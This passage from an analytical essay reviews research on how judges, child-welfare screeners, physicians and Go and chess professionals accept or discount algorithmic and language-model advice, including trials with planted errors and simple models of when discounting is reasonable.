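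The kind of error probably mattered more. A screener could catch a false zero by checking the family's file, whereas a judge who overrode a correctly calculated score had to predict a stranger's behavior over the following months more accurately than the score did. The Allegheny results therefore show that experts can notice when an algorithm has used incorrect data, but not that they can recognize a bad prediction based on correct data.

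Decision-makers can follow mistaken advice when it suits them. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations that contained human errors. For violent offences, the judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient but discount those that were mistakenly harsh.

### Overrides that serve other aims

An override that counts as a mistake on the researchers' measure may be a good decision on another. This objection is weakest for the bail judges, because the law allowed them to consider only the risk of misconduct. Judges might still care about some kinds of misconduct more than others, so Angelova and colleagues also weighted each offence by its cost to society. With that weighting, 91% of judges still underperformed the algorithm.

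Fairness doesn't explain the result either. About a third of judges produced smaller racial disparities than the algorithm, but these tended to be the more accurate judges. At least 74% of judges underperformed in each group when the researchers split cases by the defendant's race, age or education, or by the severity of the charge.

Judges may also be protecting themselves from blame. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that recommendations for leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases, possibly because judges expected less blame for a mistake if they had followed the advice. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election followed more recommendations to detain just before the vote. Misconduct hardly changed, which suggests that the election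 made judges stricter but no better at telling which defendants were risky. General caution can't explain why most judges underperformed, because the study's main comparison holds each judge's release rate fixed, but fear of blame over particular kinds of defendant still could.

The objection is much stronger in child welfare. Allegheny County DHS (2024) lists aims for its tool that include fewer missed dangers, fewer needless investigations and more consistent use of data. A screener might believe a score of 19 is accurate but still decline the report because another worker has just investigated the family. The score predicts removal from home, which depends partly on the agency's own decisions, so it does not directly measure harm to a child. Screeners declined 34% of flagged reports, but in some of these cases they may not have disagreed with the score.

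How to judge the hiring managers' decisions depends largely on whether length of stay is the right measure. A manager may reasonably prefer someone who works well for three months to someone who works badly for six. But NBER's *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring* points out that managers may also have preferences the firm doesn't share. Hiring a more congenial colleague, for example, could benefit the manager at the firm's expense.

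## Physicians trained in AI who accepted planted errors

Between June and August 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically. The researchers planted errors in half of the advice given to one group, which scored about 14 percentage points lower than the group given error-free advice.

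The researchers in Pakistan knew exactly which advice was wrong, whereas the errors in Allegheny County's risk scores were accidental and researchers had to reconstruct them afterwards. But no group in Pakistan worked without advice, so the 14 points don't measure how much harm the errors did. The results are also compatible with a good deal of selective resistance.

### Six cases with or without errors

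*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for the trial. Each physician had 75 minutes for six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT's recommendation for each one, ordinary reference sources, or both. For 22 of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained errors that the researchers meant to be subtle and clinically significant, but still identifiable by a trained doctor. The other 22 saw the same vignettes with unaltered recommendations. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

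The preprint with the results, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gives these averages:

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six vignettes | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall diagnostic score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Accuracy of the leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

Both differences are too large to be plausibly due to chance. They also probably reflect changes in diagnosis more than changes in how fully physicians filled in their answer sheets, which was a worry in the US trial of GPT-4. *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the researchers' first registration in the AEA RCT Registry, gave the leading diagnosis only 2 points, as the US rubric had. By the time they were recruiting, the researchers had raised this to 18 points and capped each other item at 1 point, according to MedPath's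 *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*.

Physicians trained in AI still sometimes accepted wrong advice in the trial. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether training helped. Physicians who sign up for a long course on AI may also be keener on AI than their colleagues.

### No group worked without advice

Qazi's talk abstract, *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?*, describes the 14-point drop as relative to "unassisted physicians". But according to the trial's registration, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the comparison group had access to ChatGPT-4o recommendations that contained no deliberate errors.

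The difference matters because wrong advice can lower a score in two ways. It can lead a physician to abandon a right answer, which leaves her worse off than if she had worked alone. It can also fail to give her the help that right advice would have given, which leaves her worse off only compared with getting right advice.

A rough calculation shows how harm from the errors and the loss of correct advice might combine. Physicians in both groups saw the same advice on the three vignettes without planted errors. If they did equally well on these, the whole difference between the groups came from the other three, where the leading diagnosis must have been right about 62% of the time in the group shown errors, instead of 90.5%. If physicians without any advice would have been right 75% of the time, about 13 points of that 29-point gap would be harm from the errors, and the other 16 would be help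 that correct advice would have given.

The flawed advice may also have done no net harm. In the same researchers' earlier trial, trained physicians without a language model averaged only 43%, although the cases were different. If unaided physicians would have scored that low on these cases, even the group that received planted errors did better than it would have without the model.

### How many of the errors they accepted

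The trial did not collect first answers, so it doesn't give follow rates directly. The equations for the mammogram experiment apply here too, with 90.5% as the accuracy on right advice and 62% as the accuracy on wrong advice. (The spread of the scores implies that nearly every leading diagnosis earned full marks or nothing, so the averages are close to the share of diagnoses that were right.) The answer again depends on how accurate the physicians would have been without advice:

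| Accuracy without advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 73% | 5% |
| 75% | 62% | 18% |
| 87% | 29% | 29% |

The physicians are very selective in the first row and can't tell right advice from wrong at all in the last, but all three rows fit the published averages equally well.

None of the rows looks like blanket acceptance. Unless right advice made physicians worse, they would have been right without advice at most 90.5% of the time, so wrong advice changed at most about 32% of their right answers. Using the adjusted difference of 18.3 points instead of the raw one raises that limit to about 40%.

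These rates count a physician who never opened the recommendation as having rejected it. If about 30% of recommendations went unopened, the upper limit on the acceptance rate for opened ones would be between 45% and 58%. That is high for physicians with 20 hours of training, but too low for them to have been copying every recommendation.

The physicians may also have been following a policy that is sensible when errors are rare. Half of the recommendations in the flawed group were wrong, and nobody had given the physicians reason to expect that. A physician who believed that ChatGPT was right in nine cases out of ten would reasonably accept some advice that she would reject if she knew the true rate.

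### A warning light beside the advice

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later preprint that the same researchers posted in June 2026, tested a remedy. This time 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six vignettes with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. For every physician, the recommendations for three of the vignettes contained planted errors.

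Half of the physicians also saw two warnings whenever they opened a recommendation. The first gave ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and the second showed a traffic light and a numerical rating for that case. The researchers set the light's colour by asking three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) how confident they were in the recommendation and averaging the answers. According to the trial's entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green at 100%.

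Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The researchers suggest such warnings could preserve clinical judgement on a large scale.

The 7.6-point gain combines all six vignettes, so it doesn't show whether the physicians kept accepting correct advice. If they accepted it as often as before, the warnings raised scores on the flawed vignettes by about 15 points. If scores on the other vignettes fell by 5 points, scores on the flawed ones must have risen by about 20.

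A warning that made physicians doubt everything could have produced the same gain, because half of the advice was wrong. Suppose that a physician is right on her own in 80% of cases, and that before the warning she follows half of the advice that contradicts her, whatever its quality. The warning might change her behaviour in either of two ways:

| | Follows right advice | Follows wrong advice | Correct if half the advice is right | Correct if 90% is right |
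|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 50% | 50% | 65% | 85% |
| Doubts all advice more | 25% | 25% | 72.5% | 82.5% |
| Doubts only wrong advice more | 50% | 31% | 72.6% | 86.5% |

General and selective doubt look identical in a trial like this one. In a clinic where the model is right nine times out of ten, general doubt would make the physician's decisions worse, while selective doubt would still improve them a little.

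The two warnings may well affect physicians differently. The figure for ChatGPT's average accuracy is the same in every case, so it can only make a physician more or less willing to accept advice in general. The traffic light can help her tell right advice from wrong, provided that it is red more often when the advice is wrong. The same physicians saw both warnings, so the trial can't separate their effects. But the researchers planned to compare results across the colours, and a gain on red cases with no loss on orange and green ones would be good evidence of selectivity.

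Even then, much of the physicians' selectivity would come from the three models that set the light. The light might also work less well outside the trial. A language model rating a planted error would often have given the right answer itself, so it has a good chance of detecting the error. It is probably worse at detecting a mistake that it would also have made. GPT-5.1 was both the adviser and one of the three judges, and this overlap would matter more for its own errors than for planted ones.

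### Dermatologists and a model's own mistakes

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* avoids both problems, because the physicians gave a first answer and the model made its own mistakes. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries answered exam-style questions, saw a language model's answer with its cited sources, and could then change their own. Twenty had at least ten years' experience after residency.

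The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They switched to the model's answer in 64.3% of cases where they were wrong and it was right, and gave up their own answer in 35.4% of cases (17 of 48) where they were right and it was wrong. The researchers describe this reliance as discriminating but not calibrated, which seems fair.

In signal detection terms, the physicians had a d′ of about 0.7 and a threshold of almost exactly zero. The prostate radiologists were about equally good at telling right advice from wrong, but their threshold was much higher, so they followed far less of both. If this comparison is sound, experts can go from seeming stubborn to seeming credulous without getting better or worse at judging advice.

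However, the comparison is between different specialities and different tasks. Exam questions with cited sources are easier to check than a shadow on a scan. The 35.4% figure is also based on only 48 cases.

### Models with a systematic bias

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave clinicians predictions from standard AI models and from models they had deliberately biased to err in a consistent way. They also measured the clinicians' accuracy without AI, which the Pakistan trials did not.

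AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that clinicians' accuracy fell to 61.7% with the biased models, below their unaided accuracy. When the biased models also gave explanations, accuracy was 63.9%, but the improvement was not statistically significant. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites the experiment as evidence that visual explanations don't eliminate the effect of biased advice.

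An explanation should be most useful against consistent errors like these, because an expert could in principle notice the pattern and then watch for it. Jabbour and colleagues concluded that clinicians may not be able to act as a failsafe against flawed AI, though they can help others understand its limitations.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a similar result from another experiment with a baseline, a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals. Right advice greatly increased their chances of a correct decision, and wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than they were without advice. The professionals were plainly not ignoring the machine, though they may still have been selective.

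### How discounting might turn into acceptance

Few studies follow the same experts as they get used to an AI, so the idea that people who discount advice later come to accept it uncritically is mostly inferred from comparing different people on different tasks. As an exception, Chen and colleagues tested the same prostate radiologists twice, and the radiologists' agreement with the AI barely rose between the two tests.

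There are still several plausible ways in which it could happen, with evidence of very different quality for each.

#### Checking takes effort

Ignoring advice and accepting it are both quicker than examining it. A physician who doesn't have time to check a recommendation has to either ignore it or accept it, and her choice should depend on whether she thinks the AI is more accurate than she is.

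A simple model shows how abrupt the change could be. Suppose that she errs 25% of the time if she ignores the AI, that checking always reveals the right answer, and that she wants to keep the combined burden of errors and effort as low as possible. If she accepts the AI's answer, she expects to err as often as she believes the AI does. If she checks, she makes no errors but spends time.

| How accurate she believes the AI is | A check costs 10% as much as an error | A check costs 30% as much as an error |
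|---|---|---|
| 60% | Checks | Ignores the AI |
| 80% | Checks | Accepts its answer |
| 95% | Accepts its answer | Accepts its answer |

When checking the AI's advice takes a lot of effort, the physician ignores all of it until she believes the AI is more accurate than she is, and then accepts all of it. When checking takes little effort, she resists selectively across a wide range of trust in the AI, but she stops checking if she comes to trust it enough.

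Real doctors don't calculate like this, and no check is perfect, but the model fits two findings. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites earlier research which found that people defer more to an algorithm when its output is harder to verify. And the child-welfare screeners caught many of the errors they could check by opening a file.

Physicians in the first Pakistan trial also had limited time, averaging twelve and a half minutes per vignette to read the case, consult any sources and write the answer. Doctors in a busy clinic may have less. The editorial that accompanied Jabbour's article warned that time pressure would probably worsen errors from automation bias.

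#### Early right answers

Early correct suggestions may build trust, as they seem to have done in the mammogram experiment. But every radiologist in it saw ten correct suggestions before any errors. Without a comparison group that saw errors early, we can't tell how much this order contributed to their acceptance of the errors.

The Pakistan trials came closer to a test, because the vignettes appeared in random order and some physicians would have seen several right recommendations before the first error. But the trials were too small for this to help much. With three right and three wrong recommendations, only one physician in five would start with two right ones, or four or five of the 22 in the first trial's flawed group. About one of the 22 would start with three.

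Physicians' trust in an AI can also stay high when it should fall. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians clear evidence that an AI was wrong and found that the physicians struggled to learn from that evidence.

In the first of their two experiments, 105 physicians with an average of 13 years' experience treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as not very sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were unrelated to the drug's effect, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

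The physicians used the drug differently depending on the label (p = 0.004). Overall, they still trusted the classification after 60 cases that contradicted it, rating its reliability at 3.65 out of 5. Physicians with a more positive attitude to AI did not rely on the labels significantly more than the others when deciding whom to treat.

Wrong labels are hard to detect partly because acting on them can make them look right. Suppose a physician gives the drug to 24 of the 30 patients labelled as sensitive and to 15 of the other 30. She will see about 18 recoveries in the first group and 13 or 14 in the second, which seems to confirm the label. To notice the mistake, she has to compare only the patients she treated, who recovered at the same 70% rate in both groups. The bail judges faced a harder version of this problem because they never learned how the defendants they detained would have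 behaved.

In the second experiment, the drug had no effect. The physicians still trusted the labels and failed to notice that the drug was useless. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found much the same with anonymous internet users, so medical training seems to have given little protection.

This is one of the few experiments that tracked how the same experts responded to a long run of evidence about an AI, although it lasted only one session. It probably makes physicians look more gullible than they are. They knew nothing about the patients except the label, so it was reasonable to rely on it at first, and because the disease was invented, they had no medical knowledge to check the label against. None of them saw the same labels from a human source, so the problem may be difficulty learning from outcomes in general, more than any special deference to AI.

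#### Seeing the AI's answer first

A physician who reads a recommendation before thinking about the case may never form an opinion that could conflict with it. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports an experiment in which both physicians and lay people deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation first. Physicians deferred particularly strongly when they saw a language model's explanation first.

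If this is right, a hospital could turn sceptics into accepters just by changing the order in which its software displays information. Evidence from other studies is less clear. The prostate radiologists deferred to their AI only slightly more when they saw its reading first. In the US trial of a customised GPT-4, physicians who saw its analysis first scored slightly higher than those who saw it second, but this doesn't contradict the Columbia finding, because greater deference would raise scores in a trial where the model is usually right.

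#### Fluent explanations

Language models write confidently whether they are right or wrong, unlike older systems that produced only a number or a mark on an image. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that this confidence makes automation bias more likely, but reports that the studies it identified had not tested the idea directly. *AI Consilium* cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations increased physicians' agreement with the diagnoses they saw, although some explanations contained serious errors.

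The planted errors in the Pakistan study all came in ChatGPT's usual style, so the study can't show whether confident prose made physicians more likely to accept them. To test that, researchers would have to give physicians the same right and wrong diagnoses both in confident prose and in a bare list.

#### Declining skill

An expert usually catches a wrong recommendation because she can work out the right answer herself. If she stopped practising because the AI did the work, she might lose some of that ability and accept more wrong advice, even if her attitude to the AI never changed. This would be the most worrying way for an expert to go from discounting advice to accepting it, because she would become worse at telling good advice from bad as well as more willing to accept advice in general. It is also the hardest to study, because it could take years and the experiments described so far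 test people over a few hours or weeks.

Comparisons between junior and senior doctors offer indirect evidence at best. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, residents assessed breast images alongside cancer risk estimates from ChatGPT-4 Turbo, some of them deliberately wrong. The residents chose the right management in 84.0% of the 150 assessments with correct estimates and 67.3% of the 150 with incorrect ones. Accuracy fell sharply among residents early in their training but stayed stable among advanced residents.

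If the advanced residents really were equally accurate with right and wrong estimates, the most likely explanation is that they paid little attention to either, not that they had learned to recognise the errors. A doctor who recognises errors but follows right advice at least some of the time should still do better with right estimates than with wrong ones, unless she had no mistakes for the right estimates to correct.

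## Go and chess professionals who learn from engines

Professional Go and chess players have adopted machine advice more fully than the physicians, judges and security professionals did. They study with engines, which are programs that play the game and estimate each side's chance of winning. They then compete without the engines.

Engines now play so much better than people that their advice is rarely wrong. Game records therefore can't show how often professionals follow wrong advice, and a professional who copied every move would do very well. The records can help show whether players learned to find good moves themselves or only memorised the engine's. Someone who has only memorised answers has little chance of noticing a wrong one.

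### Professional Go before and after AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, taken from the first 60 moves of each game. For every position, the engine KataGo chose its own best move and estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the human one:

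decision quality = 100 − (chance of winning after KataGo's move − chance of winning after the human's move)

If KataGo's move gives a 52% chance and the professional's gives 49%, the professional scores 97.

Decision quality changed little in the 66 years before AlphaGo's victory and rose sharply afterwards. Shin and colleagues also measured novelty by finding the move at which each game first departed from every earlier game in the database. The novelty score is 60 minus the number of that move, so a game that departs at move 10 scores 50. Games departed earlier after AlphaGo's victory.

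Their regression gives the size of the change in quality, in percentage points:

| Quality compared with ordinary moves before AlphaGo | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First novel move of the game | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

A gain of 0.6 points per move is small, but a player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so the gains would add up to roughly 18 points if the opponent had not improved too.

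Shin and colleagues suggest that engines improved play partly by encouraging novelty. Novel moves improved the most, although they remained slightly worse than other moves. But each game has only one novel move, so these moves directly account for about 3% of the average gain. Novelty could have contributed much more only if it led to better moves later in the game.

### Younger players and opening moves

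Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, looked more closely at 2015 to 2019, grading the first 30 moves of 24,973 professional games with another engine, Leela Zero. They took February 2017 as the turning point because DeepMind had not released AlphaGo, and an update that month to a program called Leela first gave the public an engine stronger than the best humans.

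Before Leela's update, the average professional move lowered the player's chance of winning by 2.47 percentage points compared with the engine's best move. After the update, this loss was 0.76 points smaller on average, and the improvement reached about 1.3 points by the end of 2019. Move quality seems to have changed little in the eleven months between AlphaGo's victory and the update, so professionals apparently needed an engine they could study with, not just proof that a machine played better.

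Players under 27 gained 0.20 to 0.27 points more than older ones. Choi and colleagues suggest that younger players are less averse to algorithms and more at ease with new technology. But the researchers had no data on who used an engine or how much, so older players may have resisted engines, or they may have used them just as much and learned less.

Exposure seems to have mattered, since professionals in China and South Korea improved more than those in Japan, where AlphaGo attracted less interest. Strong players improved too, with losses falling by up to 45% in the top tenth and up to 49% near the bottom.

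The younger players' advantage was mostly in the opening. It averaged 0.203 points over the first 30 moves but only 0.050 over the first 180, which implies an average of about 0.02 for moves 31 to 180. Choi and colleagues think engines help most when the board is nearly empty and the possibilities are hardest to evaluate. The opening is also the easiest part of the game to memorise.

### Grading human moves with an engine

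Both studies judge moves with an engine, and the professionals had been training with the same kind of engine. If they had copied some of its choices that were no better than the alternatives, their scores would have risen even if they played no better. An engine's estimate also assumes very strong play for the rest of the game. A move that loses two points by that standard may lose nothing against a human opponent who can't exploit it.

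The engines beat every human player, which is a good reason to accept their grades in general. It's a weaker reason to trust small differences in their grades for opening moves. Shin's group and Choi's group both found an improvement using different engines, but KataGo and Leela Zero both learned by playing against themselves and may favor the same moves.

Game results provide a more independent check. Choi and colleagues found that younger players won 53.1% of their games against older ones before 2017 and 58.5% from 2017 onwards. Ageing could explain some of this increase, because a teenager in 2015 would probably have become stronger by 2019 anyway. With controls for rank and other differences, the increase was 2.4 percentage points, and better opening moves explained only about a fifth of it. The improvement that the engine measured seems to have helped players win games, but by less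 than the raw results suggest.

In *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026) measure improvement in chess from game results instead of engine grades. Ratings only compare players with each other, so they can't easily show a general improvement, but stronger players produce a different mix of wins and draws. They found that players after the Covid pandemic got results typical of higher-rated players before it, with larger gains at lower ratings. They consider this consistent with players at every level adopting new technology. The pandemic also changed much else about how people played and trained, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of engines.

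### Whether players learned or copied

Tournament rules ban engines during play, so professionals can use only what they learned from engines beforehand. They could have gained understanding, memorised moves, or both. Choi and colleagues found that players chose the engine's top move more often after 2017, but either understanding or memorisation would produce that increase.

Shin and colleagues tried to show that memorisation was not the whole explanation. About 60% of the human moves differed from KataGo's first choice, and these improved too. A player who had only memorised best moves should have been no better than before when she played something else. But engines show several good moves, with a winning chance for each, so she might have memorised the second-best one. She might also have memorised a different engine's first choice.

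Quality also rose for moves 21 to 50, even though 99% of games had reached a sequence by move 21 that no earlier game in the database contained. This is good evidence that the improvement didn't come from memorising whole games. It's weaker evidence against memorising parts of games, because the same pattern of stones can appear in one corner while the rest of the board is new.

Professionals also responded better when an opponent departed from the engine's best line. Some of those replies could have come from memory, since players can easily learn from an engine how to punish a common mistake. But they can't prepare for every mistake, because the number of possible positions grows very quickly.

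The rise in novelty could have come from players repeating engine moves they had studied, which were new only to human games. To test this, Shin and colleagues added 600,000 simulated engine moves to the database and dated them just before AlphaGo's victory. The rise in novelty hardly changed. However, 600,000 moves is about 10,000 games' worth, far fewer than professionals could have looked at in private.

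No single test here rules out exact copying, but copying alone would have to explain all of the results. It is more plausible that professionals memorised some sequences and also became better at judging positions they had not seen.

Changes in midgame play fit this reading. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, studied professional games from 1980 to 2026 and measured how strongly the fate of each group of stones depended on other groups. After 2016, professionals left more of the board unsettled at once than before, which brought their play closer to that of the engine Leela Zero. Simple habits, such as playing farther from the last move, do not explain the change.

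This is evidence about style more than skill. Cerioli and colleagues found that players still made more errors as fights accumulated, and that the trend towards more complex positions began around 2008, years before AlphaGo. They measured that complexity with KataGo, though they checked its estimates against Leela Zero's.

### Grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's ideas

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) tested learning more directly by giving chess grandmasters new positions to solve. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that taught itself chess without studying human games, and several of the researchers worked at DeepMind.

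The researchers searched AlphaZero's neural network for patterns of activity that distinguished the lines it chose from the inferior lines it had considered. They treated each pattern as a possible concept, and kept it only if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones, and if another AI program improved at similar positions after studying examples of the concept.

In one example, White's queen and rooks are ready to attack the black king. Most players would continue the attack by capturing a pawn or piece with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves the queen away to regroup on the other side of the board. This plan is slow, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage.

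Four leading grandmasters first solved positions by themselves, then saw AlphaZero's moves, and finally tried new positions that called for the same concepts. They found AlphaZero's moves more often after the teaching than before. Their feedback also suggested that they understood its plans. Because the final positions were new, the grandmasters could not have succeeded by remembering particular moves.

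The published article says only that the results "suggest an improvement", which seems suitably cautious for a study of four people. They were compared mainly with their own earlier performance, so practice could have helped. They had also just seen a series of surprising solutions and might have guessed that the obvious move was wrong. An earlier preprint by Schut and colleagues describes cases where the learning did not carry over.

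The grandmasters were again scored on their agreement with the machine, so neither this experiment nor the Go studies measure selective resistance. A future experiment could measure it by mixing in some plausible but bad plans, presented as AlphaZero's, and checking whether the grandmasters reject them.

### Chess computers as sparring partners

Players can also learn from a machine without taking its advice. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) studies early chess computers, which gave people an opponent to practise against when human partners were scarce. The computers spread in Western countries from the late 1970s but reached the Soviet Union about a decade later, a delay INSEAD Knowledge attributes to microchip shortages.

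Gaessler and Piezunka used this delay to compare players with and without access to chess computers, using data on more than 20,000 players and 500,000 tournament games. Access improved performance. According to Choi and colleagues, only players weaker than the computers benefited, which was not true of professional Go players and modern engines. One weakness of the comparison is that the Soviet Union was going through political upheaval when the computers arrived, which could have affected players in other ways.

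These computers gave a single move, with no estimate of the chance of winning and no suggested continuation. Players learned mainly by trying a plan and seeing what happened. *Where AI Is A Game Changer*, an earlier version of the research, reports that players with access to the computers used more varied moves and tried new strategies in important games, which suggests that they were not imitating the machine.

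But players who trained with computers did not learn to exploit typically human mistakes, because the computers did not make them.

Bilalić (2024) reports in *Computers and chess masters* that the best chess players improved markedly in the late 1990s, with personal computers and the internet, and again in the late 2010s, when engines based on neural networks appeared.

### How a player can check an engine's move

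Suppose a Go engine gives its own move a 52% chance of winning and the move a player prefers only 46%. She can play her move on the board and see how the engine replies. If the reply looks harmless, she can respond and see what the engine plays next. After a few exchanges she may find that her stones are surrounded, which she can recognise without trusting the engine's numbers.

A player can check an engine's evaluation by playing out the moves, because the rules are fixed and both players can see the whole board. But she may play ten moves and find nothing wrong with her position. She then has only another number from the engine and has to decide whether to believe it, much as a radiologist does with a probability beside an X-ray.

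Players also get results quickly, since a game usually ends within hours or days, but one result is weak evidence about any single move. A player would need roughly 5,000 games with each of two moves to notice that one wins 52% of the time and the other 50%. The useful feedback comes from the engine, which evaluates every move immediately. According to Choi and colleagues, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player in 2020, said that engines had made the traditional discussion of mistakes after a game almost meaningless.

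If the source of such feedback were unreliable, players would learn its mistakes. In Go and chess, head-to-head games settle whether engines or professionals play better. Lee and other experts had expected him to win all five games against AlphaGo, and after the match nobody could reasonably claim that professionals were better. Professionals had been right to doubt earlier programs. Choi and colleagues found no improvement in professionals' play after the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, which was far weaker than a professional. Players may have ignored it, or used it and learned nothing.

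Keeping study separate from play makes it easier to check an engine's advice. A player at home can spend an hour on one move, and trying a bad idea does her no harm. She can't rely on the engine during a tournament, so she has a strong reason to understand its moves beforehand. She also keeps practising how to decide on her own.

### Chess experts who trusted advice less

Bayer, Gimpel and Markgraf (2022) built a system that gave chess players advice with explanations. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in Trusting and Following Explainable AI*, they report that players with more expertise trusted the system less.

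This need not conflict with professionals' enthusiasm for engines. Players in the experiment got advice from an unfamiliar system while choosing a move, whereas professionals study for years with engines that have beaten all of them. Strong players also have less to gain from advice because they find more of the good moves themselves.

Lower trust doesn't show that the stronger players resisted indiscriminately either. They may have been quicker to spot poor advice, or just more attached to their own moves. Chess would be well suited to testing this, because researchers could use an engine to make some of the advice wrong by a known amount and then measure how often players follow the good advice and the bad advice.

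### What medicine and forecasting lack

Doctors and forecasters rarely have all the conditions that let Go and chess players test advice:

| | Go and chess | Medical diagnosis | Geopolitical forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the expert try the alternative? | Yes, as often as she likes | Only through further tests | No |
| When does the answer arrive? | Within hours or days | After a biopsy or follow-up, if at all | At the deadline, often months later |
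| Is the machine clearly better? | Yes | Depends on the task and the standard | Depends on the question |
| When does the expert see the advice? | During study | Usually while deciding about a patient | Usually while making the forecast |

A chess player who disagrees with an engine can play out the moves against it, and the result doesn't depend on how well anyone explains them. A radiologist who disagreed with CheXpert had no such test. She could look at the X-ray again, but the program gave her only a probability. A physician can ask a language model to defend its diagnosis, and may then notice a claim that conflicts with the patient's notes. But the defence of a wrong diagnosis can sound as good as the defence of a right one.

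Doctors also have more reason than Go players to dispute that the machine is better. CheXpert outperformed most of the radiologists by one standard but not by another. A Go player can accept almost everything an engine suggests, but an expert who did so in such cases would accept many mistakes. Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because new ideas are easier to validate there than in science or medicine.

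Forecasters have the least opportunity to check whether a forecast was a mistake or just unlucky. For example, nobody can rerun the last months of 2016 to test the forecast on cyber sanctions.

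## When discounting is reasonable and what makes it more selective

Forecasters and doctors often get advice that they can't check, and giving it little weight can be correct. An expert may have relevant information that the AI lacks, she may have no record of its accuracy on cases like hers, and she will be held responsible if the decision goes wrong. But her information changes from case to case, and many people seem to give an algorithm much the same weight every time.

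### When a low weight is correct

Suppose an expert and an AI each estimate a number, and neither tends to guess too high or too low. Write h for the typical size (standard deviation) of the expert's errors, a for the typical size of the AI's, and r for the correlation between them. The weight of advice that makes her final estimate most accurate is

best weight = (h² − r × h × a) ÷ (h² + a² − 2 × r × h × a)

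| Expert's typical error | AI's typical error | Correlation of errors | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 12 | 0 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 12 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| 12 | 10 | 0.8 | 0.92 |

An expert whose errors are half the size of the AI's should move only a fifth of the way toward its estimate. In the fourth row, the AI is nearly as accurate as the expert but makes mostly the same mistakes, so she should almost ignore it. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) build a general model in which the effect of AI assistance also depends partly on how much information it adds to what the person already has.

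The last row limits this defence. If the AI is slightly better than the expert and their errors overlap as much, she should adopt its estimate almost entirely. So giving the AI's estimate a low weight is correct only if she is better informed than the AI, and she may be wrong about that.

### An AI with no local record

A doctor may also have good reason to doubt an accuracy figure that comes from other hospitals. Suppose she is right in 80% of cases, and the AI's developer reports 90%. She thinks that on her own patients the true figure is equally likely to be 90% or 60%, which averages 75%. If her errors and the AI's are independent, the chance that the AI is right when they disagree is

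(0.75 × 0.2) ÷ (0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8) ≈ 43%

Without further evidence about the case, she should keep her own answer every time. This blanket rejection is reasonable given what she knows. If she were sure of the 90%, the chance would be 69% and she should switch every time.

If the hospital tested the AI on ten cases and it was right on nine, the chance that it is right when it disagrees with a doctor would rise from 43% to about 63%. The doctor would then need another reason to keep rejecting all its advice.

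### Answering for mistakes

An expert can believe an AI and still not do what it recommends. In the model that Agarwal and colleagues use for radiologists, the cut-off for acting depends on how bad a missed diagnosis is relative to a false alarm. If it is ten times as bad, a radiologist should order a test whenever the chance of disease is above 9%. Suppose a reassuring AI reading lowers her estimate from 20% to 12%. She has taken the advice into account but still orders the test, and a study that recorded only her decision would count this as an override.

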